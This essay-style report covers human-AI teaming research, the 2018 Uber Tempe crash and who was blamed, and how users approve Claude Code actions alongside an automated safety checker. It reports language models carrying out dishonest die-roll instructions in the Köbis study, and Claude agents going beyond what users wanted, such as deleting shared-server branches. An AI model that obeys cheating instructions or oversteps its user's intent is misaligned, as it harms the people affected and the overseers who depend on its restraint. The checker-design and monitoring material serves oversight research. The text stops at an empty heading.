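People can also resist an AI teammate by doing more. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three flew a virtual spacecraft back to Earth through a series of rings. One pilot controlled thrust, one turned the craft left and right, and one tilted it up and down. Each saw only part of the surroundings.

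Ten teams consisted of three participants. In 12 others, two participants flew with "Alice", who controlled the thrust. The researchers told the participants that Alice was an AI agent that used state-of-the-art machine learning and could understand and talk to them. In fact, Alice was an experimenter who knew the task well. Psychologists use this setup, called a Wizard of Oz design, to study reactions to an AI without the faults of an actual one.

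Teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings than all-human teams (p = 0.0001), even though Alice was an expert and the thrust pilots in the all-human teams were beginners. The all-human teams did better when the rings were smaller, but there was no significant difference when the rings were large and easy to fly through. The all-human teams also did significantly better in the second and third sessions but not in the first, so the difference was not just due to initial awkwardness with an AI.

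Qin and colleagues counted how often people used their controllers in the four seconds around each ring. Both participants in Alice's teams used them more often than pilots with the same jobs in all-human teams, while Alice's own rate was similar to a human thrust pilot's. The people flying with Alice also spoke less often and more briefly, and their pupils were wider, which indicates greater arousal.

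The paper suggests that participants felt a stronger need to assert control or to compensate for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, but the counts do not measure motives. Each participant could steer in only one direction, so the extra steering took nothing away from Alice and could not overrule her. People may have steered more because they were tense. An expert might also have flown at a different speed from a beginner, forcing the others to correct their course more often.

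This second possibility arises because the two kinds of team differed in more than the participants' beliefs. The researchers ran them in separate phases, and the third pilot's skill changed along with the label "AI". The Lego experiment avoided this problem by using the same scheduling program for the robot and the human co-leader. The spacecraft study would have been more convincing if the same experimenter had flown as Alice with some teams and as a person with others.

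The drop in conversation cannot fully explain the lower scores either, because Alice's teams also did worse in trials where nobody was allowed to speak (p = 0.0016).

Participants rated Alice more highly for leadership, helpfulness and trust as the sessions went on, but their teams did not catch up. From questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that people were adapting well. Qin and colleagues provide the best measured evidence that people behave differently beside a supposed AI, but no evidence that a feeling of inferiority caused the change.

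### Skill and careers among engineers

A laboratory game cannot make people fear for their jobs, so evidence of that fear has to come from workplaces. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August that year.

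The respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work on average, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of their work. Some may have counted only work that needed no checking, while others may have included work that needed a light check. They generally handed over tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained, boring or of little importance, and kept strategy and design for themselves.

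In the transcripts, people gave the agent more autonomy over time. Between February and August, the average longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Design and planning, which people said they kept for themselves, grew from 1.0 to 9.9 per cent of use. These are shares and averages, and part of the change may reflect different kinds of tasks. Still, the engineers' description of close supervision is incomplete, and they called the boundary of what they delegate a "moving target".

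One engineer compared coming to rely on Claude to using Google Maps. The engineer first used Maps only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and now follows it even on the daily commute, trusting that it accounts for all the options. This resembles the gradual deference that Earp and colleagues describe. The engineer's reliance on Claude grew out of good experiences, and he or she never mentioned feeling inferior.

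Several accounts describe greater confidence. Engineers took on work in areas they would once have been "scared to touch". One engineer, who specialised in server software rather than user interfaces, used Claude to build a complex interface and said it did a far better job than they ever could have. When the designers were impressed, the engineer gave Claude the credit. By contrast, another respondent, who had been programming for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction and called the change "the end of an era for me".

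The polygraph examiners also faced a machine that challenged them in their own field. People may mind being outperformed mainly at the work they take pride in. This would explain why the engineer cheerfully credits Claude with the interface while the expert dismisses a contradiction. It is only a conjecture, since it combines an old experiment with a handful of interviews.

Some of the engineers thought their skills were fading. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may erode those skills. One person worried less about losing the ability to write code alone than about losing the ability to oversee the AI safely. Bainbridge made this argument in 1983, and here the overseers themselves are making it. Some deliberately did tasks without Claude to stay sharp. Others did not mind, because they either expected to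 recover the skills if necessary or doubted that anyone would need them again. Nobody tested the engineers' skills, so the study is evidence only that some worried about losing them. That worry also differs from a feeling of inferiority, because a person can accurately notice that she is out of practice.

One engineer was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually "do everything" and make "me and many others irrelevant". Another said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Others were hopeful, including one who had expected to be scared or bored by now but was excited to be able to do so much more. Some people who know the technology well therefore fear being replaced, but the interviews do not measure how common that fear is.

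Even a very confident employee might have this fear. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. They worked on real product problems, alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as teams without it. An employee who reads this result could reasonably ask whether the company will keep paying for the colleague or save the money.

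Anthropic employees had also begun to go to Claude first with questions they used to ask each other. One estimated that they now took 80 to 90 per cent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team had not changed. Where it had, people had chosen to ask Claude because it was convenient, whereas the students in the mountain-rescue experiment had to share a chat with an AI that talked constantly.

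The survey was not anonymous, and the respondents were telling their employer about its own product, so they may have exaggerated the benefits. That makes their complaints somewhat more credible. But people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 who replied. There was no comparison group, and newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the models available at the time.

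### Deference without a feeling of inferiority

Outside work, some users treat a chatbot as an authority on their own lives and let it decide matters they would normally decide themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be disempowering people. In some, Claude passed definitive moral judgement on a third party. In others, it wrote an entire personal message on a matter of values, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

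Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. The rate was considerably higher for personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over the period studied. The researchers assessed potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, not teams, so their figure cannot be used to estimate how often workers defer to an AI teammate. A person who asks a chatbot how to answer her partner has no colleagues to object and no manager who will check the result. More relevant to the 2018 prediction is the finding that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. If deferring to the machine had felt humiliating, we would expect lower ratings for those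 conversations.

A machine may also influence people who do not accept it as an authority. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made moral judgements and learned that a group of people or an AI model disagreed with them. In interviews afterwards, those who had worked with the AI did not regard it as a definitive guide to morality. One reread a question and decided that their own answer had been the more moral one. Another said that the AI had "led me to think as if it were murder". This participant thought the AI could assess a situation faster than a person but could not deviate from the moral norms uploaded into it.

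*Out of sync* (2026), a study of student teams that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks, cites evidence that people usually see AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth. Someone who thinks an AI teammate is better at the task may therefore still feel superior to it in other ways, and a questionnaire about competence alone would miss this.

There is stronger evidence that people reject an AI's advice when they feel threatened than that they defer to it because they feel inferior. When Elkins and colleagues reduced the threat in an experiment, experts became more open to a machine's advice. People who did defer, such as the engineer who made the maps comparison and the chatbot users, had found the machine useful or pleasant, and nothing indicates that they had first lost confidence in themselves. Automation bias does not require a loss of confidence either. None of these studies measured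 people's confidence before and after a machine outperformed them and then tracked whether they accepted its bad advice, so feeling inferior could still lead people to defer.

In the first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), with about 300 participants, people paired with an AI took more responsibility for a moral failure at work than people paired with another human. Their average ratings were 47.8 and 40.8, respectively. The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and ratings varied more among those paired with an AI. If people react the same way when they have only nominal control, they may blame themselves for decisions that the AI in effect made.

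## The Tempe crash and the question of who is blamed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

Vasquez could have taken control of the car at once by touching the brake pedal or the steering wheel. Whether this control was more than nominal depends on what the car did, what she could have seen and how Uber had arranged her work.

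### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the United States agency that investigates transport accidents. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk but under street lighting.

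| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) | Looks down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looks down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looks down |
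| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and tracked Herzberg as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in that lane. Its designers had also left crossing the road outside a crosswalk off the list of goals it could assign to a pedestrian. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

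Another design decision then delayed the response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and gave the driver time to act, but the driver got no signal that the second had begun. If the hardest braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert came a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg, too late for any driver to respond.

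The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

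### What the driver could have done

Records obtained by the police show that a television show was streaming on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. The NTSB also analysed video from a camera facing her and found that she spent nearly 11 minutes, or 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

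An attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, because the car was still coming out of a curve. Once the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg would have been in plain view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The colleague was easier to spot than Herzberg would have been, though, because the officer knew what to look for and was driving at 5 miles per hour.

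Vasquez therefore had real control for as long as she watched the road. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she kept the formal right to overrule the machine throughout the drive, and she could inform herself by looking up. But she had to do this on her own, because Uber's design gave her no information about an object that the sensors had been tracking for over five seconds. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system on an ordinary Volvo would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact.

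### What the safety board faulted at Uber

When Vasquez began her training, every test car carried two people, one watching the road and one noting unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made the notes quicker to enter, and having one person per car let the company run more cars. The NTSB found that the change also gave the driver more to do and removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties.

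Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had a clean disciplinary record, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

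Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety but had no experience in doing so.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against their loss of attention, all because of an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department by supervising testing weakly.

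Visual Expert, a commentator's website, argues that this conclusion contradicts the board's own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The two are compatible, because a predictable failure can still set off a crash. But an explanation that considers only the person who failed leaves out why nobody had prepared for a predictable failure. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also made the Volvo's emergency brakes work alongside its own system. Uber made these changes within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have made them beforehand.

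### The criminal case

Tempe lies in Maricopa County, which had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, the county passed the decision on charges to Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a letter of 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and she returned the case to Maricopa. Her office gave no further reasons for the decision, which came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the crash. Polk also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, according to Carrier Management (2019).

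In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year, according to the local television station ABC15. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that road safety advocates criticised the charge because it held her accountable but not her employer or the car's designers.

Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence is a felony that can become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions and that, with only one employee in the car, a crash had been a matter of time.

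The plea also left a dispute about the evidence unresolved. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. She was looking away from the road in each version, but if her lawyers were right, she was distracted by her employer's messages rather than by entertainment, and Uber would bear more of the responsibility.

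Vasquez lost her job, waited more than five years for the case to end and was convicted. Uber faced no criminal charge. The company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019) after the state's governor suspended its permission to test there.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision, an operator who takes the blame for a failure protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the control room or cockpit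 had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

Applying the idea to Vasquez requires separating blame, legal liability and moral responsibility. Blame is a reaction people direct at someone. Legal liability is what a court can impose under its rules. A person is morally responsible if the outcome is rightly attributed to them. The NTSB's "probable cause" is none of these, because the board does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports from being used in lawsuits for damages.

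Elish's concept fits best where operators had little control. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to fly the aircraft and misunderstood it. Vasquez had an easier task, and there is a good case for holding her responsible. She had accepted a job whose main duty was to watch the road, and Uber had trained her for at least three weeks. The training used motorised dummies to teach drivers to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She also looked at a phone for a third of the trip. Bainbridge's evidence that attention fades after about half an hour concerns people who are trying to keep watch, so it excuses her less than it would a driver whose mind had wandered.

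The operator had no control over the rest of the system. She did not decide that the software would discard Herzberg's earlier positions, hold back braking or replace Volvo's emergency brakes, or that she would work alone. Those decisions made it much more likely that a moment's inattention would kill someone. Uber also had reason to expect inattention, because it had already caught 18 drivers using phones even though it hardly checked.

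Vasquez was therefore responsible for failing to watch, and Uber was responsible for relying so heavily on one person to watch. Her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's, because moral responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. She was a moral crumple zone in a limited sense, because only she was prosecuted although others had made many of the decisions that made the crash likely. The case does not show that a jury would have convicted the company. A poor safety culture is not in itself a crime, and Polk's office never explained its reasoning.

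Someone who signs for an AI teammate's work is in a similar position. If she has time to read a report and signs it unread, she is responsible for not reading it, however good the AI's earlier reports were. An employer that gives her 300 reports a day to sign shares responsibility for what she misses. She may still have to answer for an error she had no practical chance of finding, and this would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than the Tempe crash.

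### When nobody seems responsible

A different worry is that nobody would be responsible at all. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know what it would do and could control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. He concludes that it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that the machine cannot be responsible either because it is not a moral agent.

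The Tempe crash fits this argument poorly. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would class Herzberg as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle. But people had chosen the rule that discarded her earlier positions and the one-second delay, and the consequences of both could have been analysed beforehand. Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. A company can be responsible for failing to protect people against errors in general even if it did not foresee the particular error.

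*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* cites a contrasting idea, which the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls "responsibility abundance", where blame is hard to assign because there are too many candidates. This describes Tempe better, because a driver, a company, a state agency and a pedestrian all contributed. With so many candidates, the risk is that people will blame whoever is easiest to identify.

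### Experiments on who gets the blame

The same 2026 paper reports four studies, with 1,801 people recruited online, on whether people tend to hold the human responsible even when they have no evidence about who made the mistake. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, with some imagining themselves as the employee and others judging somebody else. In the first study, they held the employee slightly more responsible when the other team member was an AI, and the three later studies found larger differences. The table gives the results of those three studies, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

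| Employee and mistake | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else, falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Somebody else, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Oneself, loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Somebody else, discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Oneself, discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

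In every comparison, people held the employee more responsible when the employee worked with an AI. This increase did not differ significantly with the seriousness of the mistake. It was about as large for wrong file numbers, which only caused another team to work overtime, as for falsified client information. People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to others, but working with an AI raised both.

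The 602 participants in the second study also rated how autonomous each team member was. They saw the employee as much more autonomous when the other member was an AI. This accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's responsibility. The researchers explain that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and role, so they assume that its human teammate was free to decide. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain the increase.

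The evidence that autonomy caused the shift is weaker than the evidence that the shift occurred. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to match the other. A stronger test would vary how much freedom the AI had and check whether blame changed too. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and every scenario involved bank loans. The sliders also didn't let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's developer. Someone who thought the bank had bought a faulty system could only place the responsibility on one of the two team members.

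The third study, with 296 people, bears on the 2018 prediction that people would feel inferior. Those teamed with an AI did not report a significantly greater threat to their self-worth than those teamed with a colleague. People who did feel threatened took less responsibility for the mistake. However, the scenario did not describe the AI as better than the employee, so the study tested whether working with an AI is threatening in itself, not whether people feel threatened when the AI outperforms them.

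These experiments cannot explain why prosecutors charged Vasquez, because the prosecutors had video of her looking away. But the experiments suggest that in a less clear case, where a team leader signs a report that turns out to be wrong, both the leader and others may assume that the leader had discretion over it simply because an AI wrote it. The researchers recommend recording who could override the system and how its recommendations entered the decision. Such a record would help a leader who had only nominal control, since it could show that the assumption was false, but it would count against one who had time to check and did not.

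### Letting a machine cheat

The employee in the loan scenarios had done nothing wrong, but people can also use a machine to do something they would hesitate to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants saw a die roll and could earn more money by reporting a higher number than the one they saw. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it for them.

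Honesty depended heavily on how people instructed the machine. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75 per cent when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, and further when they chose its training data. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest. Someone who sets a goal can ask for profit without spelling out the lie, as a written rule would require. The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

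Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. Participants did not consistently ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the person. However, the language models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, which people often refused even though cheating would have earned them money. Explicit prohibitions against cheating in the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

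The die-roll results are compatible with the loan experiments, in which people took on more responsibility beside an AI. The loan experiments asked people to assign responsibility after harm had occurred, when they couldn't avoid the question. In the die-roll experiments, nobody asked about responsibility, and the interface let people profit without stating what they wanted. The same person could give a machine a vague and tempting goal and later accept the blame.

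For a team leader, this shifts part of the responsibility from approving work to giving instructions. If she tells an AI agent to reach a sales target and does not mention honesty, she has made a choice, even if she never learns how the agent met the target. She also loses a safeguard she may never have noticed, because a human subordinate might object to a dishonest order or quietly fail to carry it out, while the agent may comply. Elish's operators took the blame for things they barely controlled, whereas a leader who sets such a target has considerable control and may escape blame because her instructions look innocent.

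### A jury that divides the fault

A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide the fault among several parties, as one in Miami did on 1 August 2025. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

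The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. It also asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which she refused to do in February 2026.

Like Vasquez, the driver looked away from the road while a machine drove, but he was a private motorist who was also pressing the accelerator, while she was an employee testing an experimental system. The standard of proof also differed, because a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the people suing Tesla only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not. The verdict shows that a jury can hold an inattentive driver mostly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay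 for its part, but given these differences, it does not show that Arizona should have convicted Uber.

A driver can still face criminal charges when a manufacturer's system was involved in the crash. Newsday describes a December 2019 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

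The Florida verdict should give a team leader little comfort. One jury's division of fault does not bind another, and the driver still received the larger share. If a leader signs off on work produced by a defective AI, the company that supplied it may still be liable, but she would still have a duty to check the work. A payment by the supplier would not settle whether she deserved blame, because a court can divide damages by percentage without deciding how much control she had over the work.

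## Approval requests in coding agents

In the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez had to notice the danger by herself. A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, can instead stop before a risky action and ask a person for permission. The person then knows when she has to decide and can take as long as she wants. But she may have to decide hundreds of times a day, and most of the requests are probably harmless.

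Much of the evidence on how people respond to approval requests concerns Claude Code and comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Researchers outside Anthropic have interviewed and surveyed people who use coding agents.

### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what it may do without asking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network. It can read the project's files without asking.

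Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are side versions of a program that people work on separately. The agent looks for branches that seem out of date, writes a command to delete them, and shows it to the developer to approve or refuse. If she approves, the agent runs the command, reads the result and chooses its next action, which may lead to another request. If she refuses, the branches stay.

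She has formal authority over each of these steps because the command cannot run without her consent, but her real authority depends on whether she understands what she is approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a similar case in which the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A developer who sees that the command targets the server can prevent the loss, but her control is only nominal if she clicks "approve" without reading.

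Users can also write a rule that approves a type of command in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. For a larger task, the agent can first present a plan, which the user can reject before any files change. A plan may cover dozens of steps, so approving or rejecting it can matter more than many decisions about single commands.

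### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People let a coding agent do more without asking as they get used to it. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent.

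More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent but haven't necessarily stopped supervising it. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company sees as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

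The interruption rate is weak evidence for this, because it counts turns rather than actions. In an invented example, a new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns, and each turn contains 10 actions, so she interrupts once every 200 actions. An experienced user interrupts 9 per cent of turns, but each contains 30 actions, so he interrupts only once every 333 actions. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

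People also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that new users start with approval requests switched on, so some of the later change may come from people adjusting their settings. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

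Interviews suggest that close monitoring is rare. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers seldom watched an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suggest that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly.

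The interviews and the usage data are compatible if people interrupt an agent when they notice a task dragging on. People who do this have real authority over the turns they stop. But an agent can also do damage quickly and without any sign of trouble, and an interruption rate does not measure how many turns people should have stopped but didn't.

In data from companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore be least involved in the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

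### Commands and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent it had reported in March. By contrast, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. The company suspects that many people approve single commands by reflex.

We would expect these rates if people paid more attention to plans, but the rates don't prove that they do. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of them were harmless. Plans may deserve rejection more often because they contain more choices, and a user may reject one just to get a revision. To test whether people are paying attention, someone has to give them a request they clearly ought to refuse.

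### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

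Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated checker, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the checker blocked 937 (89 per cent). The table shows how their decisions overlapped.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
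| **Checker allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers as second reviewers would have helped little, because they rarely caught what the checker missed. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The commands the checker missed were apparently hard for people to catch as well.

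The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The checker's performance stayed the same. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between people and the checker. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, while others may already have had a habit of approving everything or seen no reason to be careful in a test environment. Anthropic's experiment does not separate these explanations. The difference matters for improving human review, because shorter sessions would help a tired reviewer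 but not one who does not understand the command.

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects, where a mistaken approval could destroy months of work, so this figure may not apply to everyday work. But they would have to block dangerous requests at more than six times the testers' rate to match the checker, and even at three times that rate they would block only 41 per cent. The checker would therefore probably still outperform a typical user when the danger is obvious.

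The results do not show how either reviewer treated harmless commands. A checker that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. Anthropic's March figures make such indiscriminate blocking unlikely, since an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary Claude Code actions inside the company.

### How the automated checker decides

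The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to approve something. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. File edits within the project skip the checker because developers can review them later in the project's saved history.

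In March, Anthropic also tested the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The checker let 17 per cent of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

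The checker therefore has to judge both what is dangerous and what the user has delegated. A developer who stops to think can judge what she has delegated better than the checker can. The March post accordingly describes auto mode, in which the checker replaces the user's approval, as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, Anthropic compared the checker with an average user and found it at least as safe on every measure it tested. Both statements can be true because the average user does not review every action carefully.

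### Harm in actual sessions

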